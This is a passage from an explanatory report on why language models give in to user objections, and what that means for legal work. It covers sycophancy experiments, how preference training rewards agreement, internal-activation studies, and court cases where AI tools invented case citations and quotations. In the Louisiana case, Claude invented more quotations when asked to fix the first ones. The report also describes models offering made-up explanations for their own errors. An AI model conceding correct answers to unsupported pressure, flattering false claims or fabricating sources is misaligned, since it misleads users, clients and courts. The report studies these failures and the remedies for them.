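Rereading is the hardest of the three to observe. While the agreement is in the context window, the model can draw on clause 1 at every token it writes, so the test is whether its second answer depends on the content of clause 1. A reply that quotes the definition and counts the days is some evidence that it does, but an apology followed by a new date is no evidence.

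### What in the user's message changes the answer

Gupta and colleagues point out that sycophancy benchmarks usually fix the wording of the objection and whether it names another answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) varies both, and separates what the user does (asks again, agrees or objects) from any answer the message contains.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, so that every kind of message followed the same first answers.

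| The user's next message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the answer | 8 | 2 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 71 | 12 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

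When the user said only "you're wrong", the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones, so accuracy fell by half. When the user stated the correct answer without objecting, the model corrected 70% of its errors, and adding "you're wrong" raised that only to 80%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, adding the objection made the model less likely to abandon a right one. Tran attributes nearly all of the effect to the answer the user names. That is true of the corrections, but an objection alone made the model abandon almost as many right answers as a false suggestion did.

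Other open models behaved similarly. In every full-size comparison that Tran retained, stating the correct answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in tests that included OpenAI's o3. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%.

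Tran next tried to fix the 81 errors, all of which had survived one request to answer again. Repeating the request fixed two of them by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. Asking the original question in a fresh chat fixed none. Given the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of the errors, but also on 62% of the right answers. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

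The fresh-chat result is less surprising given that Tran generally had the model pick its most probable token at every step, so the same question should nearly always produce the same answer. Products usually add some randomness, which makes a different answer in a new chat more likely, but the stable errors that Wu and Xiao found persisted even with randomness.

Tran repeated the test on four models, with the method and a threshold fixed in advance. Under the main scoring rule, each message that didn't contain an answer repaired fewer than 15% of the errors. Tran also gave the models one sentence retrieved from reference documents. The best-ranked sentence that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of the errors, while the best-ranked one that lacked it repaired 2% to 12%. On questions the models had been getting right, sentences without the answer reduced accuracy to between 30% and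 78%. A contract tool that responds to an objection by fetching the wrong clause could therefore leave the user worse off than one that fetches nothing.

### Why room to reason makes a difference

These repair rates differ from Lee's finding that Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers after a bare objection, and much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A model can work out the answers to many exam questions, but trivia questions depend on facts it has to have learned, and reasoning rarely supplies a missing name.

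Lee's questions were also multiple-choice, so the correct answer was in the conversation from the start, and a model could sometimes find it by guessing. Guessing can't explain the whole result, though. Even if Qwen3-4B had replaced every wrong answer with a random pick from the other three options, it would have corrected only about 33% of them.

Tran mostly asked for brief answers and never asked the models to reason step by step, so the paper doesn't rule out that reasoning could correct persistent errors. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its errors, close to the 15% in Tran's main experiment. The two studies are compatible if an objection helps mainly by giving the model another chance to work out the answer.

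A contract question can resemble either kind, depending on whether the model has the definitions it needs.

Models also seem more likely to concede when the user's claim is harder to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always held on to well-established facts under every kind of pressure. On logic puzzles, they accepted the user's wrong answer more often when it took more clues to refute. The kind of pressure explained almost none of the variation. If this carries over to contracts, models will be most likely to accept misreadings that take several clauses to disprove, which are also the ones a busy user is least likely to check.

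### Training that rewards agreement

The most common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they would choose, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced sycophancy to these preferences. They found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

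Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference of this kind makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of reply y to message x becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the probability before this stage of training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every reply that agrees scores one point higher than every reply that corrects the user. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, which is a probability of 40%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to less than 3%. Preference training should therefore do the most damage where the model was already unsure.

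To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with a mistaken user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The share was slightly higher when the user had written, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

On the other questions, rewards were higher for correction. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where rewards were higher for agreement and fell on the rest. So preference training doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic overall, although in their comparison the preference-trained model was more sycophantic than its predecessor. Commercial developers' reward models may behave differently.

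Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest, but haven't tested, that the problem may be worse when the person who writes a question also rates the replies, because someone with a misconception will tend to reward a reply that agrees with it. This would matter especially for expert documents, where a rater who misreads a clause may mark down the correct reply.

### The pull of earlier answers

Another cause lies in the conversation itself. The first answer stays in the context window, where it influences everything the model writes next.

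In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had already given them, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about shapes, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. A wrong suggestion from the user had a similar effect, lowering accuracy by 39%.

Repetition reduced accuracy further. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, one planted mistake lowered the accuracy of three small open models by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, the researchers planted the same wrong option ten times. When the seven open models then answered incorrectly, they chose that option at least 75% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random.

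The user never objected in these experiments, so the results explain why a model repeats a mistake better than why it gives in. But a concession also becomes part of the conversation, so once the model has told the manager that the papers are due on 15 March, that date can influence later answers just as 1 March did.

Nam and colleagues open with a familiar experience, in which a model keeps suggesting the same failed fix for a bug until the user starts a new session and gets a fix that works. Tran also started new chats, but they didn't correct the errors, probably because those errors came from the model's training. A new chat only removes mistakes that the conversation introduced.

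### Stubborn and easily swayed

Models tend to stick with their earlier answers, yet a user can make them change an answer with five words. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found both tendencies in the same models.

In their main test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it an answer supposedly from another language model and told it how accurate that model was. They had made up this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. They showed Gemma its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others, and they measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

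When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. Without advice, seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence well above what the evidence justified. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, so it depended on the answer being presented as Gemma's own.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the first answer is right becomes

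$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

and the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless it had started out at least 96% sure. It even deferred to an adviser that was right half the time, which on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. In that case, it usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%. Overall, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have when the first answer was hidden, and about twice as far when it was visible. Supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

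Simple flattery doesn't explain this well, because a flattering model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. However, all these models are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning first. The advice also came from another model, which may not carry the same weight as a user.

### Does the right answer survive inside the model?

Some researchers have looked for the right answer in a model's internal activity when the model concedes. The evidence is mixed and comes from open models, most of them small.

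Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a user's wrong opinion to exam questions, and seven models adopted it 64% of the time on average. The researchers also estimated which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each of the 32 layers through which it processes text. A preference for the right answer emerged between about layers 16 and 19 when the question came without the opinion, but a strong preference for it never formed when the opinion was included. So in this model, the user's opinion seems to have stopped the right answer from emerging, rather than overruling an answer the model had already reached.

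*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) did find that models internally distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. The study used simple sums and factual questions that the models could demonstrably answer correctly. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement looked nearly the same, but by the middle layers a simple measure could tell them apart almost perfectly. The researchers could also increase false agreement while barely affecting true agreement. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, since a model may carry a signal that the user's claim is false without ever forming a strong preference for the correct alternative.

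Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, identified some of the attention heads involved in sycophancy. Attention heads are components that move information from one part of the text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion had begun to influence the answer by about layer 12, several layers before the answer was fixed. Disabling a few heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. In two other models, the opinion was carried by more heads.

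A bare "Are you sure?" acted through different attention heads, which suppressed the model's original right answer. That fits Tran's results. A challenge that names an answer gives the model something to adopt, while a bare objection only weakens the answer it had.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B represented sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in much the same way, while Llama 3.1 8B represented them more distinctly.

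### Why "I misread clause 4" proves little

When a model apologizes, it often explains its mistake with a sentence such as "I misread clause 4." A person who says this has usually just reread clause 4, but a model generates the sentence as it does any other text, based on what is likely to come next in the conversation. The sentence is a plausible reply to an objection about a contract, whether or not clause 4 had anything to do with the mistake.

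The model may be explaining an answer it didn't give. The models Nam and colleagues tested treated planted replies as their own, and on controversial topics they changed sides more often to match a planted reply than to match the user. They would presumably have apologised for planted mistakes too, though the researchers didn't test this.

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against other measures, and they often disagree. When the user in Tran's study supplied the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 60% to 85%, but its stated confidence fell by 15 points. Tran had also trained a probe to recognise right answers from the model's internal activity, and its score rose. But the score also rose when the model merely repeated a wrong answer, so it wasn't a reliable guide to the truth either. The pattern varied between models, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose. Tran also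 cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal pattern behind stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one that tracked accuracy.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but the answer can still fail to match that reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* therefore scores the two separately, and under its instructions an answer can count as sycophantic even when the reasoning before it looks sound. In Tang and colleagues' long arguments, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually wrote the correct fact just before conceding.

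None of these studies tested apologies about contracts. A researcher could do so by editing clause 4 before the model replies to the user's objection. If the model gives the same new answer and explanation whatever the clause now says, it didn't use the clause. Without such a test, the user still has to check a claim like "I misread clause 4."

### When conceding is reasonable

A model can be right to concede, because the user may well have more expertise. Suppose a model answers 1,000 contract questions and gets 900 right, and a lawyer objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. That makes 80 justified objections and 45 mistaken ones, so 64% of the answers the lawyer objects to are wrong. An objection is therefore good reason to doubt the answer, even if the lawyer doesn't explain it, but it isn't a reason to choose a particular replacement, such as 15 March.

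Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is a useful habit taken too far. They say that models revise their answers in response to new information from any source, but give too much weight to unsupported claims. They also argue that a concession should be judged by the evidence available at the time, because that evidence doesn't always show whether the claim is true.

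One study tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models from 2026 by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user, and the higher a source's stated accuracy, the more often they adopted its answer. When a user and a more trustworthy source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

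The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced the models about as much as before, which is some evidence against the idea that they agree in order to please whoever reads the answer. Preference training could still be a cause, since it may have taught the models to agree out of habit, regardless of who reads the answer.

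A low sycophancy score can also hide a tendency to reject correct suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time, but Opus 5 still did so only 27% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was often wrong to reject them.

Giving in to users and accepting valid corrections seem to rely on some of the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In two small open models, researchers switched off the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophancy. The models gave in to users less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

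An experiment can distinguish reasonable deference from sycophancy only if it controls how much information the challenge contains. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) challenges right answers with pressure that adds no information, and wrong answers with relevant evidence. A rational model should keep the right answers and change the wrong ones. But a model that accepts any evidence would also pass, so a fuller test would include misleading evidence and sources of varying reliability.

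Kumaran and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the advice was no better than a coin toss, so any change of answer in response to it was a mistake. Gemma changed its answers anyway. Wang and colleagues found a different failure in seven models, which adopted a wrong opinion almost equally often from self-described beginners and experts. The 2026 models do take account of a source's reliability, but an unsupported claim still sways them more when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party.

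A user who negotiated a contract clause and one who says they haven't read it could raise the same objection. A model that weighs evidence should doubt its answer more when the objection comes from the user who negotiated the clause. If the definition is in its context window, the model should check clause 1 in both cases.

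## What happens when professionals rely on a model to correct itself?

Court filings are the best public evidence, because opponents and judges check them and judges publish what they find. In several cases, a lawyer relied on a model to fix, check or confirm something a model had written, and invented material still reached the court.

### A corrected brief in Louisiana

Herbert Brooks sued the hardware chain Lowe's after tripping over a security cable in one of its stores. His lawyers filed a brief asking the court to keep certain evidence from the jury. In *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (2026), Judge Jerry Edwards describes finding a citation that looked wrong. The brief quoted two words from an earlier case, but the page it cited had nothing to do with evidence. Edwards then checked the rest of the brief and found seven quotations, from six cases, that didn't appear in the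 opinions.

A second order, on 18 May 2026, explained what had happened. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted it in *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). One of Brooks's lawyers had used Claude to write the brief and given the draft to a law clerk, who found that Claude had invented quotations. The lawyer told Claude about the errors and left it to correct them. Claude invented more, and the lawyer filed the new version without reviewing it.

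The clerk's check worked on the first draft. If the clerk had also checked the second, the court would probably never have seen the false quotations.

Telling a model that a quotation is wrong doesn't give it the judge's actual words, and in Tran's trivia tests, objections that left out the right answer rarely led to a correction. If Claude couldn't look up the opinions, it could only write another plausible quotation. A model with access to the case law might have done better, but somebody would still have had to check its quotations.

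These quotations would have been hard to spot by reading the brief alone. All six cases are real, so checking that they existed would have revealed no problem. Two of the quotations differ from the originals by a single word, such as "policy" where the opinion has "purpose". Others help the client much more than a real quotation probably would. Brooks had undergone surgery without first letting Lowe's have an independent doctor examine him. The brief quoted a New York court as saying that a decision to have surgery isn't spoliation (the destruction of evidence), but that sentence isn't in the opinion. The case may still support the argument, but the brief made it look as though a court had stated it in the words Brooks needed.

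Edwards fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Edwards still granted the request in part, despite the false quotations.

### Three rounds of AI review in New York

A trademark case in New York ended much worse for the client. In June 2025, a lawyer for the defendant Affable Avenue filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against it. The brief cited 60 cases, and 14 of them didn't exist. A lawyer for another defendant noticed within two days and sent a list of the false citations, including eight real cases that didn't contain the words the brief quoted from them.

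Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), recounts what Affable's lawyer said under oath about checking the brief. The lawyer had no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, and didn't have time to use them at a law library. The lawyer ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, then used Paxton AI to check citations, and finally ran the brief through AI again. The lawyer suggested that these checks had introduced the false citations, which then passed for corrections, and admitted never fully checking the citations in person.

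The three rounds of AI review described in many accounts of the case are weak evidence of how well such reviews work, because Failla found the explanation incoherent and accepted only that AI had invented the cases. The three tools may have missed 14 fake cases, one of them may have added some, or the reviews may not have happened as described. Whichever happened, looking up all 60 cases would have exposed the 14 that didn't exist.

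The lawyer's replies to the court made things worse. The first appeared to be AI-generated and included a quotation supposedly from *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 decision about fake citations. The words came from a law firm's article about that decision. A later brief cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, even though the lawyer had previously cited the real *Himmelstein* case correctly.

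In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's conduct over all three filings, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and kept filing unchecked citations after several warnings. In October, the court also ordered Affable's lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

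Two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* tried more directly to have a model confirm its own work. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. After the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The copies seemed to support the brief, but they came from the same source as the citations, so they were no evidence that the cases existed.

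Lawyers can also correct a brief without re-examining its argument. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case summarised by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), someone deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The court called this a cover-up.

### What the case counts can show

Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has built the main public list of such decisions. It covers invented cases and quotations, misdescribed cases and other false material. The list contained 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026, and The Straits Times reported 1,600 from 35 countries in June. Vaquill found 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. That is about five additions a day since May, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin learned about only recently.

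By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Lawyers were involved in 4 entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October.

A law firm can't use these numbers to estimate how likely its own AI-assisted brief is to contain a false citation, because nobody knows how many such briefs lawyers have filed. The 587 entries would be about one in 170 if American lawyers had filed 100,000 of these briefs, and about one in 17,000 if they had filed ten million.

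The true number of false citations is also unknown. The list depends partly on people sending in cases, and it leaves out errors that lawyers fixed before filing or that nobody noticed. But it also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record a warning instead of a penalty, and Vaquill counted professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

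The increase is hard to interpret for the same reason. Models may be no more likely to invent cases than they were in 2024, but more lawyers use them, and opponents and judges now know what to look for. Fee awards like the one in the New York case give opposing lawyers another reason to check. Still, a rise from 14 to more than 350 within two years means that better models haven't solved the problem, although Matthew Lee, a British barrister, had expected them to. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth entry in October, up from two or three known cases in February 2025.

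Comparisons within such lists are equally risky. About 64% of the British entries involve people representing themselves, but the barrister warns that this doesn't establish who makes more errors. The Straits Times reports that specialised legal tools appear more reliable than general chatbots in Charlotin's data. That may be true, but establishing it would require knowing how much lawyers use each kind, and in most American entries involving lawyers, nobody identified the tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that search real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

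The list is more useful for finding out what goes wrong. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A tool that only checks whether a case exists would miss nearly half of these errors, including all seven quotations in the Louisiana brief. It could miss a larger share in practice, because invented cases are the easiest errors for an opponent to catch and so are probably overrepresented in the list.

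Misread contracts almost never appear in this record. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but if a model gives a consultancy a deadline of 1 March instead of 31 March for its papers, the mistake may never reach a court. Even if it does, the judge may never learn that a model made it.

### More people, same mistake

Having several people sign a document doesn't help if each assumes someone else has checked it. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over error-filled briefs. One had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs, and the other three had signed them without checking. In Mississippi, lawyers on both sides of the same case filed AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

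Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes another Mississippi case, in which a temporary order cited a nonexistent decision, invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI. The district court said the draft should never have been published and called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 an appeals court disagreed and gave the case to another judge.

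### Corrections that readers miss

In these cases, people trusted false output. A reader can also make a mistake when a model's reply contains a correction that is easy to overlook.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this by turning exam questions in five languages into statements, most of them false, and giving them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, the user was a student who wanted search terms related to the statement, or a professor who wanted academic papers about it. Lawyers make a similar request when they ask for cases that support an argument without asking whether the argument is sound.

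The models disputed the statement in 65% of their replies to the students and professors and left it uncorrected in the rest. About 45% of the replies that disputed the statement (29% of all replies) also affirmed it, for example by calling it insightful before adding that experts increasingly see it as an oversimplification. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both most often, in 60% of its replies. When models did both, most tended to put the affirmation first.

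Professionals may get vaguer corrections than beginners. Every statement the models were given was false. Among replies that disputed a statement, plain refutations seemed more common when the user was a student than a professor. Models also disputed a statement less often if the user said it came from a textbook instead of a friend. Both habits would make sense if professors and textbooks were usually right.

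The researchers then tested whether such replies change people's minds. They recruited 300 online participants who spoke English, German or Chinese, and randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of reply:

- a plain refutation
- an indirect correction
- an affirmation followed by an indirect correction
- an affirmation alone

Each participant read five replies to the student's request and rated how accurate the statement was before and after reading each one. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers said they were evaluating the model's suggestions and asked participants to list three search terms they would use.

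Among English and German speakers, only plain refutations reliably moved beliefs in the right direction, and the effect was modest. After reading one, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. After an indirect correction, both figures were about 29%.

One likely reason is the length of the models' replies to such requests. They averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the correction. The subjects were also difficult, and someone looking for search terms has little reason to read every line closely.

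Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that began with an affirmation and then indirectly corrected the statement changed beliefs significantly. This difference could reflect different conventions about disagreement, but it could also be chance. If 300 people were spread evenly over three languages and four kinds of reply, each group would have only 25.

These participants weren't professionals, and nobody had asked them to look for errors, so a lawyer checking a brief should do better. We don't know how much better, because neither the court cases nor this study measures how many of a model's errors a careful professional catches. Measuring that requires a test with planted errors, like the one He and colleagues gave two finance students. But those students weren't reading work that a model had supposedly just corrected, and a supposed correction could make a reader either more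 trusting or more suspicious.

The researchers also found that starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" could make it dispute false statements more often, though it sometimes disputed true ones too. They didn't test whether readers were better at noticing those corrections.

### The duty to read

American courts hold the lawyer who signs a document responsible for checking it, under rules much older than ChatGPT. They haven't banned AI from legal writing.

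The main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who submits a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable case for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), which both Failla and Edwards quote, an appeals court said that this inquiry requires, at the very least, reading the authorities the document relies on. By that standard, Affable's lawyer would have broken the rule even if Failla had believed the lawyer's whole account of the three rounds of AI review.

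The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI is more flexible. According to Vaquill, the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task, and law firm managers must set clear policies on AI use. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is stricter. It fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations. The court said no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer hasn't personally "read and verified", according to Straight Arrow News.

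For court citations, the stricter standard seems right. The seven false quotations in Louisiana show how much a lawyer could miss by checking only a sample, even if sampling might be reasonable with a reliable tool, and one invented case can be enough for a penalty. If it takes ten minutes to find and read the relevant part of each case, checking the 60 citations in the New York brief would take ten hours, or $5,750 at the $575 hourly rate Failla accepted for the lawyer who reported the errors. That is far less than the $38,877.59 award, but the checking would use up much of the time a lawyer hoped to save by having a model write the brief.

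Courts also consider what lawyers do after someone challenges their work. Edwards praised the Louisiana lawyer's honesty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. A third suspended two lawyers for six months and said that disclosing their AI use and apologising when they corrected the record might have reduced the penalty.

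Courts outside the United States expect similar checks. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing clients before it, as The Irish Times reported in *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026). Her submissions cited nonexistent cases, fictitious paragraphs of real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The court said she should have checked every AI-generated reference and argument against an authoritative source, such as the court's database.

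Rule 11 applies only to documents submitted to a court. A lawyer who uses AI to review a contract still has professional duties to the client, but usually no judge or opponent will check the review. The manager who asked when the retailer's papers were due isn't a lawyer, and would have to choose to open clause 1, because no court rule requires it.

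## What makes a model re-examine a claim?

An objection sometimes makes a model rework the problem. In one experiment in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models worked out whether a counter in a small program would end above a threshold, and a user then disputed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its second replies when the user raised no objection. Under four of the six polite objections, it did so in 70% to 91%, and about 85% or more of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without visible working. When the user asserted the opposite, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

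Both models come from Anthropic and faced the same objections, so whether a claim gets re-examined depends heavily on the model. Users can't retrain it, but they can change the message, the accompanying text and the checks that follow.

### Asking instead of asserting

The easiest remedy is to ask a question without giving a view. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the questions and assertions, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a 15-point scale. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored higher by 24% of the scale. Scores also rose as the user expressed more confidence, from a plain statement to "I believe"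 to "I am convinced".

The researchers then had models turn assertions into questions before answering. On the scale of their statistical analysis, this reduced sycophancy more than simply telling the model not to be sycophantic. The reduction was about 2.7 times as large when a separate model did the rewriting and about 1.6 times as large when the answering model did its own.

None of this measured accuracy. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own study, states that the prompts were artificial, had no factually correct answer and involved no second turn. A dispute about a contract deadline differs from those prompts because it usually has a correct answer and always involves a second turn.

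Models tend to go along with a view the user states, even when a question follows it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" drew 24 points more agreement on average than the question alone, and 105 of the 106 models moved in that direction. Many newer models no longer agreed so readily with "Luna is the better choice, right?", but they still went along with a preference stated in a separate sentence. So a manager who writes "I think it's 15 March. When are the papers due?" probably loses most of the benefit of asking.

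A user who objects without stating a preferred answer can still sway some models. On moral questions, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found almost no relation between how much an opposing opinion swayed a model and how much a challenge with no stated opinion did. A fairly confident opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict 38 points more often than no message did, while a mild challenge changed it only 5 points more often. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the challenge.

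A neutral question is better at preserving a right answer than at fixing a wrong one. It avoids both kinds of pressure, but it adds no information, and asking again fixed hardly any errors in Tran's trivia tests.

### Quoting the contract

A user who thinks an answer is wrong can paste in the disputed passage as evidence, ideally labeled as the document's text. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* gave four small open models evidence after they had answered incorrectly. When the evidence followed the words "Here is a reference note", the models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors on average. When the same evidence followed "I think", the correction rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower. Even with the reference note, correction rates were between 7% and 17% for common misconceptions, compared with 59% to 90% for other questions.

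The user can also require the model to quote the words it relies on. The studies discussed here don't isolate how this affects a disputed answer, so the case for it is practical. The user has no way to confirm a statement like "I misread clause 4", but a text search can show in seconds whether clause 4 contains a quoted sentence. Searching the six opinions would have exposed all seven false quotations in the Louisiana brief. But an accurate quotation doesn't guarantee a correct reading. The model in the Termination Date example could have quoted clause 18 perfectly and still answered 1 March.

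Written working can protect wrong answers as well as right ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tested this by putting different first answers into Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations. Compared with no pressure, pressure made the model drop a correct answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often if the answer included a full, correct calculation, and 17 to 32 points more often if it gave only the result. When the calculation contained one planted mistake, the model corrected the wrong answer in 57% and 38% of its replies under two kinds of challenge. These challenges had 29 and 41 points less effect than they had on a wrong result without a calculation. The protection of right answers was uncertain on new problems.

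A long reply does not prove that the model checked anything. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that when models kept their answers, their replies were longer and more often contained phrases such as "I maintain". This is only a correlation, and the mistaken calculations show that a model can defend an error at length.

### Checking what the model received

If clause 1 never reached the model, rewording the objection won't supply it. The best-supported remedy is to supply the missing definition, which fixed 209 errors and introduced only 6 in Wu and Xiao's tests. But it is hard to know when a definition is missing.

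In *RagHarnessDebugger*, Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for such gaps. It answers questions about non-disclosure agreements from the ContractNLI dataset, starting with a keyword search for relevant passages. It then checks whether those passages cover every defined term they mention. It also has Jev, the TypeSafe AI model, rank up to 30 of the passages that the search left out by how much they would help decide the question, with "none of these" as one of the options. The system treats any passage ranked above "none of these" as evidence that the search may have missed.

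These and other repairs raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the contracts used for development and by 3.7 on a separate set. The repaired system was 1.1 and 2.4 points more accurate on the two sets than a model that read the whole contract. By subtraction, reading the whole contract was 2.5 and 1.3 points better than the keyword search alone. For a short agreement, uploading the whole contract therefore gives a user a good part of the benefit without special software. Non-disclosure agreements are usually short, though, and models tend to become less accurate as documents grow.

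### Asking the model to review its own answer

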